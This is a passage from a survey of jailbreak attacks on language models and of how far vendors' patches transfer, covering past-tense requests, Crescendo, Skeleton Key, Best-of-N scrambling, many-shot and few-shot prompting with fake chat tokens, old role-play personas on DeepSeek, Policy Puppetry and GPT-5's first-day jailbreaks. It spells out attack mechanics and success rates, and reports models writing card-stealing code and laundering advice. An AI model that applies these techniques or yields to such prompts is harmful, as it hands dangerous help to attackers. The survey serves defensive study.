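The weakness was easy to remove, and the patch also worked on requests that were not in the training data. But removing it completely raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to about a fifth. Those requests were deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would have met far fewer false refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more training data to improve the trade-off. The training mix with 2% refusals was arguably the better patch. The model trained on it compared well with Llama 3 8B, which answered 27% of past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones.

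Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report how the patched model handled the future tense or any other jailbreak, so their test shows only that the fix transfers from one set of requests to another in the same tense. The result fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, though the failure to generalize across tenses is surprising because refusal training in English often carries over to other languages. This may be because a model represents the same idea similarly in each language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that it represents different tenses more separately.

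OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, were also vulnerable. The summaries of o1's reasoning sometimes included a note that a request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. Its answers were often less specific, so the 78% success rate for o1-preview probably overstates the help an attacker would have received. An input filter in front of the o1 models blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

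The past-tense trick still worked two years later on image generators. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), with up to eight tries, the past tense alone worked on 41% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 57% of requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro. The future tense was again weaker, at 20% and 30%. The results suggest that safety training for image models did not routinely cover a weakness known since 2024, but they don't show that an earlier fix had failed, because these were new products.

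### Crescendo and Skeleton Key

A filter that checks each message separately is unlikely to catch a jailbreak in which every message is innocent. Crescendo, which the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), exploits this. The user starts with a general question about the topic and then keeps asking for a little more, referring each time to what the model has just written. On the bookseller's chatbot, a user might begin with the history of detective fiction, move on to motives in this novel, and then ask for more about one motive until the chatbot has practically named the murderer.

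According to Russinovich and colleagues, models tend to continue a pattern and to give weight to recent text, especially their own. They compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. The text changes from one conversation to the next, so a company has no fixed wrapper to block. Many-shot prompts also use a long context, but they fill it with invented examples of harmful answers, which a filter can recognise much more easily.

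Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with ten tasks and at most four attempts at each. When a model refused, they usually edited the last question and tried again. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of these, Gemini Pro wrote the harmful text but a filter on Google's chatbot then caught it. Several tasks only asked for a misleading article or a violent scene, so the total doesn't measure how often the models gave seriously dangerous help.

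Crescendo also overlaps with the past-tense method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that one of Crescendo's published conversations ends with a past-tense question, and that this question often works on its own. A patch for past-tense requests might therefore have stopped some Crescendo conversations too, though neither paper tests this.

Microsoft reported Crescendo to the other affected companies before publication. In April 2024 it announced changes to its own AI products, including its Copilot assistants. Its filters now checked the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. Microsoft found that this made Crescendo considerably less effective, even without retraining the filters. This suggests the patch could transfer to other versions of the attack, because it does not depend on any particular wording, but Microsoft did not give success rates from before and after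 the change.

In June 2024 Microsoft disclosed Skeleton Key, a jailbreak closer to the old role-play prompts. The user persuades the model to change its rules so that it adds a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing. In Microsoft's tests that spring, the method worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. GPT-4 resisted it in a user message but not in the system prompt. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Evil Confidant a year earlier. Microsoft told the other companies, used a classifier called Prompt Shields to block the method for models it manages on its Azure cloud service, and updated Copilot. Microsoft again published no test of reworded versions.

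Skeleton Key is a recognisable wrapper, and such wrappers have become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally worked less well on newer ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the least effective of four kinds of attack on both models. TAP, a program that revises its prompts, was the most effective, succeeding in 5.02% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.52% on Opus 4.8.

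Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Their protection carried over to new single-message attacks much better than to multi-turn conversations. Earlier work had found that they cut the success rate of various unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reported that automated Crescendo conversations succeeded 54.2% of the time against an open model with this protection. The two figures come from different tests, and the model that scored the conversations was sometimes too generous, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

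*Automating Deception* (2025) compared requests sent with and without the preceding conversation. Including it raised GPT-4o's average jailbreak rate by 12.1 percentage points, and the GPT-5 models also became more vulnerable. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini refused more of the offensive requests when the conversation was included. Gemini 2.5 Flash was barely affected, with jailbreak rates of 0.2% for illegal requests and zero for offensive ones. Multi-turn jailbreaks therefore vary in effectiveness between models, though the results do not show whether Google had trained specifically against them.

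*ADVERSA* (2026) tested newer models, but in too few conversations to support firm conclusions. An attacking model held five conversations with each of three target models. It jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 once each. Three of the four successes came in the first round, so earlier exchanges could not have contributed to them. The attacking model also refused to write some of its messages to Gemini, which may have made Gemini look safer than it was.

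### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues published Best-of-N sampling in December 2024. A program takes a forbidden request, randomly changes capital letters, scrambles the letters within words and alters some characters, then sends the result to the chatbot. It repeats this with new versions until one gets an answer. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Typing errors had already made some blocked wrappers work again in 2023, but Best-of-N sampling relies only on random changes.

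The success rate rises with the number of versions, *N*, according to a power law:

−log(*ASR*) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *ASR* is the share of requests answered after *N* versions, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. If *b* is 0.5 and 100 versions are enough to get half of the requests answered, the formula gives a success rate of about 0.1% for one version and 93% for 10,000.

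This is slower than if every request had the same chance of success on every try, in which case the share of requests still unanswered would shrink exponentially. Some requests are much easier than others. The easy ones succeed within a few tries, and further gains then depend on the harder ones, which take many more attempts.

Blocking one scrambled prompt, like blocking one suffix, achieves almost nothing. But the curve is regular enough that a company can run a modest number of tries and estimate the results of many more.

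Other researchers soon proposed a defence that does not depend on the chatbot's own refusals. A second language model repeatedly checks the prompt for dangerous requests and signs of a jailbreak before the chatbot answers. This defence blocked every successful prompt from the original Best-of-N experiments and 99.8% of those from a replication, while letting almost all ordinary prompts through. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did the checking nearly as well as Claude.

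With Llama 3 8B as the evaluator, the defence caught slightly more dangerous requests when they were scrambled than when they were spelled normally. The random changes that help a prompt get past a chatbot's refusals also make the evaluator more likely to flag it. An attacker who scrambles less is more likely to get past the evaluator but less likely to get the chatbot to comply.

However, the test used prompts chosen because they fooled the chatbot alone. An adaptive attack would keep searching until a prompt got past both the chatbot and the evaluator. If 1 in 100 versions fools the chatbot and the evaluator misses 0.2% of those, about 1 in 50,000 gets past both. The attacker would need roughly 500 times as many tries as against the chatbot alone, and an account that sends tens of thousands of garbled versions of the same forbidden request should be fairly easy to spot and ban.

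## Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 to 2025

Many-shot jailbreaking differs from Crescendo in that the attacker, not the chatbot, writes the earlier answers. The prompt contains up to several hundred made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, and it ends with the question the attacker wants answered. With the bookseller's chatbot, the exchanges would show an assistant telling readers how other novels end, and the last question would ask for the murderer's name. Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in April 2024, along with several fixes they had tried at Anthropic. Most of the fixes only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.

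### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given a list of English words with their French translations, it will usually translate the next English word, even without being told to. This is in-context learning, and it tends to improve with more examples, which researchers call "shots".

Researchers had already tried jailbreaks with a few harmful examples, but safety training usually blocked them. Hundreds of examples did not yet fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), released with the paper, context windows held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, at the start of 2023. A little over a year later, some held 1,000,000 tokens, or several long novels.

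Anil and colleagues used a model without safety training to write the harmful answers. They shuffled the examples, formatted them as a conversation, added the final question and sent everything as a single message. The standard version of the attack needed access to the API, the interface for software developers, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

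In the main test of harmful requests, five examples never worked against Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. Success was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts in that test. In another test, which used yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, enough examples made GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 give the undesirable answer nearly every time. Getting a model to do this is much easier than getting it to write detailed instructions, so a separate run on *HarmBench*'s requests better indicates the danger. In that run, 128 examples got Claude 2.0 to answer 31% of 200 requests. PAIR, the best method against that model in *HarmBench*'s own tests, had a 2% success rate.

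The examples did not have to cover the topic of the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore does not need to already have the kind of answer they want, and a single set of examples, if varied enough, could work as a universal jailbreak.

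### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log *P*] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. The left side is the same kind of loss that GCG is designed to minimise, so lower values are better for the attacker. *C* sets how high the loss starts, *α* sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples, and *K* is its floor.

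To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and the harmful answer is a single word, such as "yes". With one example, the loss is 8 and the chance of the harmful answer is *e*^(−8), or about 0.03%. With four examples, the loss is 4 and the chance is 1.8%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the loss, so with 256 examples the loss is 0.5 and the chance is 61%.

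If *K* is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. A fix can raise the whole line by increasing *C* or flatten it by lowering *α*. The table continues the illustration with one fix of each kind.

| Examples | No fix (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.5) | Higher start (*C* = 16, *α* = 0.5) | Flatter slope (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
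| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

The higher start cuts the chance from 14% to 1.8% in a test with 16 examples, which makes it look like a good patch, but an attacker can cancel it completely by using four times as many examples. The flatter slope does nothing against a single example but is far better than the higher start against 256. Raising the floor would also work, because with *K* = 3 the chance in this illustration could never exceed about 5%.

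For answers longer than a word, the formula does not give the attack success rate. Any one exact wording of a long answer is very unlikely, even from a model that would readily write a similar one. Anil and colleagues used the measure because it detects changes even when almost every attack fails.

They found similar power laws for harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions from examples. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary in-context learning, in which case a company could have trouble removing one without damaging the other. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples. (Best-of-N sampling has a power law too, but *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits it to the number of attempts.)

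### The fixes Anthropic tried

A short context window would stop the attack but would also remove the benefit of long prompts. Anil and colleagues first looked at ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the line moved up but its slope stayed the same.

Anthropic's researchers then trained the model to give harmless final answers to many-shot prompts containing up to ten examples, many of them harmful. In tests with up to 30 examples, the training again made the attack less effective at any given number of examples, but did not slow its improvement as examples were added. Reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, gave the same result. Anthropic's post concludes that this kind of fix "merely delayed the jailbreak".

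Delaying the attack can still help, because each equal step up in the line multiplies the number of examples needed, and the attack might no longer fit into a limited context window. But attackers can move the line back down. Anil and colleagues added an opening phrase of agreement to every answer, a trick from Wei and colleagues' work on competing objectives, and the attack improved at every length they tested. Adding GCG suffixes helped a great deal with no examples but much less with many, possibly because a suffix depends on its exact position in the prompt.

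Changing the format of many-shot jailbreaks didn't weaken them. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and translated the conversations into another language. A filter that looked for long runs of the usual labels would probably miss these changes. The attack's effectiveness still increased at about the same rate as examples were added, and it seemed slightly more effective overall, perhaps because the new formats were further from the model's safety training.

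Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better, at least in one version. Anil and colleagues tested two additions against attacks with 205 examples on requests about deception:

| Addition to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 harmful questions with refusals, placed first | 54% |
| A warning before the attack and a reminder after it | 2% |

The warning told Claude that the next question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. The results were similar with fewer examples. Anil and colleagues left the effect on ordinary use for later work and did not report an attack designed to get around the warning, so the 2% is only a promising first result.

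Anthropic's post attributes the drop in attack success rate from 61% to 2% to one of several methods involving "classification and modification" of prompts, while the paper attributes it to the warning text alone. Anthropic also said it had told other AI developers about the attack in advance and had deployed some mitigations. It did not specify which ones, so the 2% cannot be taken as the success rate against Claude as customers used it. Later defences built around trained classifiers rely much more on filtering.

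### Fewer examples, and harmless ones

Two months later, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) returned to the version of the attack that uses only a few examples. Many open models still had context windows too small for hundreds of examples, and a handful of ordinary examples almost never worked on Llama 2 7B Chat.

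Chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Zheng and colleagues suspected that a model tends to start answering after these tokens, so they inserted copies of them into the attack's examples. They then searched for a good set of examples by repeatedly swapping one for another from a large pool, keeping a swap if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with the target word. With four examples on Llama 2 7B Chat, the tokens alone gave a success rate of 26%, and adding the search raised it to 96%. The attack also exceeded 90% on Llama 3 8B, but it needed more examples.

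The search swaps whole examples rather than single tokens, so the text stays readable and perplexity filters did little to stop the attack. SmoothLLM, which had exploited the fragility of suffixes, also did little, and the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time with eight examples. Putting two refusals in front of the prompt cut the success rate of a two-example attack from 58% to 20%, but that of an eight-example attack only from 96% to 94%. Anil and colleagues had already found this defence similarly weak against 205 examples.

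OpenAI does not publish the markers that GPT-4 uses, so Zheng and colleagues tried markers from open models. With two examples, the best of these markers combined with the search succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 44% for the plain version. A company can delete such markers from user input to a chatbot it runs itself, but not from input to an open model that someone else is running.

For open models, developers have to build the defense into the weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. *PANDAS* (2025) still reached success rates above 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples, on all three of its sets of requests. It modified the attack with positive affirmations, negative demonstrations and a better choice of topics.

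Adding examples did not always make the attack more effective in the *PANDAS* tests. This may be because 8-billion-parameter models make poor use of very long prompts, or because safety training had concentrated on particular numbers of examples. The second explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, some many-shot patches fit the length of the published attack, much as other patches fit its wording.

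Kim and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of harmful examples, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to patch it. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 requests that the models refused when asked plainly. They compared prompts of the same length containing about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples.

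The examples did not have to be harmful. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked better than harmful ones at every length. Repeating one harmless example, or filling the space with meaningless Latin-like text, also worked. Filters therefore lose much of the advantage they have against the original attack, whose prompt contains hundreds of harmful answers.

Most of the prompts also opened with a malicious instruction, so the results don't show that any long text is enough to jailbreak these models. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The long filler may therefore further weaken refusals that the malicious instruction has already weakened. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that harmless text matters. Combining harmful requests with long, harmless,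 model-written text raised attack success rates on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models. The position of the request within the prompt made an important difference.

Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The base model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. The tuned model resisted harmful examples better than the base model did, but it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. A patch trained on the published attack could easily produce this pattern, but instruction tuning changes much else about a model, so the comparison cannot show that Meta's many-shot training was responsible.

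The two main studies disagree about whether varied topics make the attack stronger. Anil and colleagues found that they do, while Kim and colleagues found that topics hardly mattered. Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples, whereas Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that examples may work better when the target model has not seen such material before.

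### Can training flatten the slope?

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from Anthropic's paper, although Panickssery worked on both. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, which here means deleting the real user and assistant markers from a user's message, so an attacker has to make up substitute labels.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the real markers and half used made-up ones. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The table gives the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate when the attack used 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of questions.

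| Attack | Original model | Markers deleted | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insulting the user | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The second and third sets came from sources outside the training data, so the patch transferred to new requests. It also made the model's vulnerability rise more slowly with the number of examples, and on three of the four sets there was no sign of a rise. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the transfer to the made-up labels in the training data, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. They suspect that deleting the markers worked so well partly because a small model struggles to understand unfamiliar labels. A larger model would probably understand them better and so be easier to attack.

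Differences in attack length may also explain part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so they were checking whether the fix extended to attacks longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery ran an easier test. They trained on up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48 of either, so their flat slopes show that the fix holds within the lengths it was trained on.

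On the first set of questions, the slope flattened but did not disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, would jailbreak the fine-tuned model on these questions. They considered this infeasible because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit. Ackerman and Panickssery also did not test the long harmless prompts that had worked for Kim and colleagues.

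The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, learned a new task from examples just as well, and scored about the same on a standard conversation test. In long everyday conversations, though, Claude rated the original model's answer better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because of a change in style. A variant that also trained the model on the invented assistant's harmful answers flattened the slope even more, but Ackerman and Panickssery dropped it because the model might have learned to give harmful answers itself.

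In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to editing the prompt and left the model unchanged. They first tracked how two small open models represented the same harmful request as more harmful examples were added to the prompt. With one example, the request's activations lay among those of other harmful requests. With 16, they lay among those of harmless requests, and each increase in between moved them closer to the harmless group. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each harmful example shifts the activations in roughly the direction that training on it would.

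Their defence adds a single harmful question and its refusal after the user's request. They report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot attacks and Crescendo on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One refusal at the end apparently did more than the 20 refusals Anil and colleagues placed at the beginning. Position is a plausible reason, since part of Anthropic's successful warning also came last. The result fits the theory less well, because these models process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the request can't alter the activations of the request itself, only what the model computes afterwards.

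He and Li (2026) write in *For Research Purpose Only* that existing long-context attacks may no longer work on newer commercial models. A long prompt can still help an attacker if its content is relevant to the request. Their attack, which opens with about 9,000 tokens of conversation about AI safety research, succeeded 80.7% of the time on average across GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also relies on other techniques, such as splitting the request across separate sessions, so that figure does not measure the effect of the long context alone.

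## Old jailbreaks on other companies' models and on new releases, 2025

A jailbreak that has stopped working on ChatGPT may still work on a chatbot from a company that has never defended against it. It may also work on the next ChatGPT model, since a newly trained model doesn't automatically keep its predecessor's protection. The 2025 evidence that old jailbreaks still work is strong for other companies' chatbots and mixed for new models. Much of it comes from security vendors, which have a commercial reason to find weaknesses, so it matters whether universities or government agencies found the same thing.

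### DeepSeek and the role-play prompts of 2023

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), published that month by the security vendor KELA, describes two role-play prompts from 2023 that had worked on GPT-3.5 and also worked on R1. The "Evil Jailbreak" casts the chatbot as an evil confidant, and "Leo" casts it as a character without restrictions. As the evil confidant, R1 gave detailed advice on laundering money and wrote a program for stealing credit card data.

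KELA wrote that OpenAI had patched the Evil Jailbreak in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least in its original wording. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, who found that Evil Confidant often worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but never on GPT-4. But they tested GPT-4 within two months of its release, so the prompt may never have worked on it as a user message. "Patched" may be too strong for GPT-4, though OpenAI's later models clearly had a protection that R1 lacked.

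KELA gave no success rates and recommended its own testing product at the end of its report. It also noted that R1 had produced a table of OpenAI employees' private details that appeared to be false, so R1's answers were not necessarily useful.

Within days, KELA also got the evil persona and an older prompt, in which the model plays a grandmother, to work on Alibaba's new Qwen 2.5-VL, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. Another vendor, Palo Alto Networks, got Crescendo and two other known techniques to work on DeepSeek. Those results are weaker evidence of missing patches, because other companies had not clearly fixed these techniques either. Deceptive Delight, one of the three, had an average success rate of 65% across eight models a few months earlier.

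The best independent evidence came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, an updated R1 called R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. It adds that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts and ran DeepSeek's weights locally. DeepSeek's own website might have blocked some of the answers.

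CAISI is independent of the security vendors but not neutral. Its evaluation followed from a presidential plan to study Chinese AI, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. Even so, a gap of 94% to 8% is hard to explain by political bias, and it is consistent with KELA's earlier findings. Open weights probably don't explain the gap either, because gpt-oss, one of the American models evaluated, also has open weights.

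DeepSeek could have tested R1 before release against the old prompts, which had been public for about two years. At the fifth level of change, where the user takes an unchanged jailbreak to another company's model, protection depends mostly on whether that company tests its model against known jailbreaks.

A later Chinese model suggests that a company can catch up. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the open model as moderately robust to public jailbreaks. CAISI tried 30 jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one for the final test. On 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the time, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. All 30 jailbreaks were public, so Z.ai may have trained on them, and the test can't show how GLM-5.2 would handle new ones.

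GLM-5.2's protection also had large gaps. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. A patch to a later version does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

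### A jailbreak left public for seven months

DeepSeek was a newcomer, but *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) reported that established companies also left known jailbreaks unfixed. The researchers, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, started with a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many of the leading models they tested, including commercial ones. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards of nearly all the models.

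Some companies may have blocked the Reddit version but not the variant, which would explain the difference between "many" and "nearly all". This is uncertain because Fire and colleagues published no success rates and did not name the models on which either version worked. Some models that resisted the Reddit version might never have been vulnerable to it. Withholding the names and the prompt makes misuse harder, but it also prevents others from checking the result or seeing which companies later fixed the problem.

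The researchers reported the jailbreak to several large companies, directly and through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Several never replied. Others answered that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution* gives a slightly different account, in which one major company did not reply and others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. It also quotes Fire as saying that "every model we tested" gave illicit answers, a stronger claim than the paper makes.

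These replies are a simpler explanation than technical difficulty for why some jailbreaks survived. A company that considers a jailbreak minor may not try to patch it, and the jailbreak's survival is then no evidence of how well a patch would have transferred.

### Seventeen chatbot products

Most people use chatbots through a finished product, which may add its own system prompt and filters to the underlying model. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested 17 such products, with results as of 10 November 2024. This is again a vendor's study, by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 chose the products from a list of the 50 most popular and did not name them in its results.

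The testers worked by hand through each product's website, using its default model. They tried eight techniques for each of eight goals. Five goals concerned harmful content, such as malware or hateful text, and the other three concerned leaks of private information. They wrote five prompts for each technique and sent each prompt five times to each of the 17 products, for a total of 425 attempts per technique and goal.

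| Technique | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Storytelling | 52.1–73.9%, depending on the goal |
| Role-play other than DAN | 48.5–69.9%, depending on the goal |
| Bad Likert Judge | 45.9% on harmful content |
| Crescendo | 43.2% on harmful content |
| DAN | 7.5–9.2%, depending on the goal |
| Repeated word | 2.4% for leaking training data, 0% for other goals |

In storytelling, the user places the forbidden request inside a fictional narrative. In Bad Likert Judge, the user asks the model to rate how harmful different answers are and then write examples that match the ratings. Storytelling worked better than either of the multi-message methods Unit 42 tested, although multi-message methods did better on average, as Unit 42 had expected. That average covers only two multi-message methods, both chosen for their strength, while the single-message average covers six techniques, some of which hardly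 worked.

The most informative result is that DAN had almost stopped working by late 2024, while characters such as an unethical scientist or a malicious hacker still succeeded about half the time or more. Whatever the companies did about DAN did not extend to role-play in general, which is a failure at the third level of change. Claude v1.3 had broader protection against role-play in 2023.

DAN's low rate is believable because it is close to the average that Shen and colleagues measured for widely shared wrappers on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. Unit 42 attributes DAN's decline to improved safety training aimed at known attacks. That explanation is likely but untested, because the study has no earlier results for the same products. The study also gives no success rates for plain requests, so some of the storytelling successes may be answers that a product would have given anyway.

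The repeated-word attack, which OpenAI had filtered by January 2024, still worked on one product. Overall, the attack succeeded in 2.4% of 425 attempts, or about 10 times. If all of those successes came from the 25 attempts on that product, the attack worked there about 40% of the time. After printing one letter several thousand times, the product began to reproduce text from a mathematics website.

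Unit 42 confirmed the leak by finding the same text on the live page. This is weaker proof of memorisation than Nasr and colleagues had, because the web product might have looked the page up. If the leak was genuine, a weakness OpenAI had fixed remained open elsewhere almost a year after publication. Unit 42 suspects that products built on older or private models are most at risk. A very low average success rate across products can hide one that is still vulnerable.

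### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025 the security vendor HiddenLayer announced a universal jailbreak called Policy Puppetry, which combines the old technique of role-play with a new format, a prompt made to look like a policy file. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* explains that a model that treats the text as policy may follow it over the system prompt and its own safety training.

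The method worked on models from eight developers. HiddenLayer listed GPT-4o and the new GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 to 2.5, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Microsoft's Copilot, the Llama 3 and 4 families, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x22B. Some models needed small changes to the prompt, so no single text worked on all of them. The list also doesn't show how often the method worked on each model. HiddenLayer, which sells security tools, concluded that companies need additional ones.

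Nobody appears to have published a retest of Policy Puppetry on later models, so it is unclear which of the eight developers fixed it, or whether one developer's fix also stopped the versions written for the others' models.

A CERT/CC advisory published that month independently supports the broader point that one jailbreak can work on many companies' models. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, described two other jailbreaks that worked on several services with almost the same wording. One of them, called "Inception", sets one fictional scenario inside another and affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness in popular AI systems.

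Such results are evidence that jailbreaks transfer from one company's models to another's. They don't show whether patches also transfer, because no company had yet responded to the new jailbreaks. KELA's test of DeepSeek is more useful for that question because it used prompts that other companies had had two years to respond to.

### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the method Yuan and colleagues describe, which rewards safe and helpful answers, and released it on 7 August 2025. Within about a day, three security vendors reported jailbreaking it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

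NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail from GPT-5 in three messages. It combined storytelling with Echo Chamber, a method it had introduced in late June, in which the user plants ideas in a conversation and has the model build on them. The same researchers had jailbroken xAI's Grok 4 in two days, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. Tenable also got a Molotov cocktail recipe, in four messages, by posing as a history student and gradually asking for more detail, as in Crescendo.

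Microsoft had told the other affected companies about Crescendo more than a year earlier, but a similar approach still worked on OpenAI's new model. The historical pretext was not new either. In January 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Dave Kuszmar had got past GPT-4o's safeguards with Time Bandit, a method that sets the conversation in a past era. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had published their past-tense results the year before. These prompts differ but use a similar idea, so OpenAI may have fixed each published version without blocking the next one.

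A single Molotov recipe is weak evidence of serious danger, because such recipes are easy to find elsewhere. The third vendor, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios, which better indicate how often GPT-5 failed. The table combines figures from Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) and United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*.

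| System prompt | Tests GPT-5 failed | Tests GPT-4o failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 71% |
| Basic | 43% | not reported there |
| Hardened | 45% | 3% |

By these figures, the newer model was less secure than GPT-4o, and a system prompt written to resist attacks protected GPT-4o far better than it protected the newer model. One of the most effective attacks disguised the text of the request, a technique SPLX had already used on Grok 4 and two Chinese models. SecurityWeek also quotes an SPLX prompt that gives the model a new name and tells it that it is not ChatGPT, much like the persona scripts of 2023.

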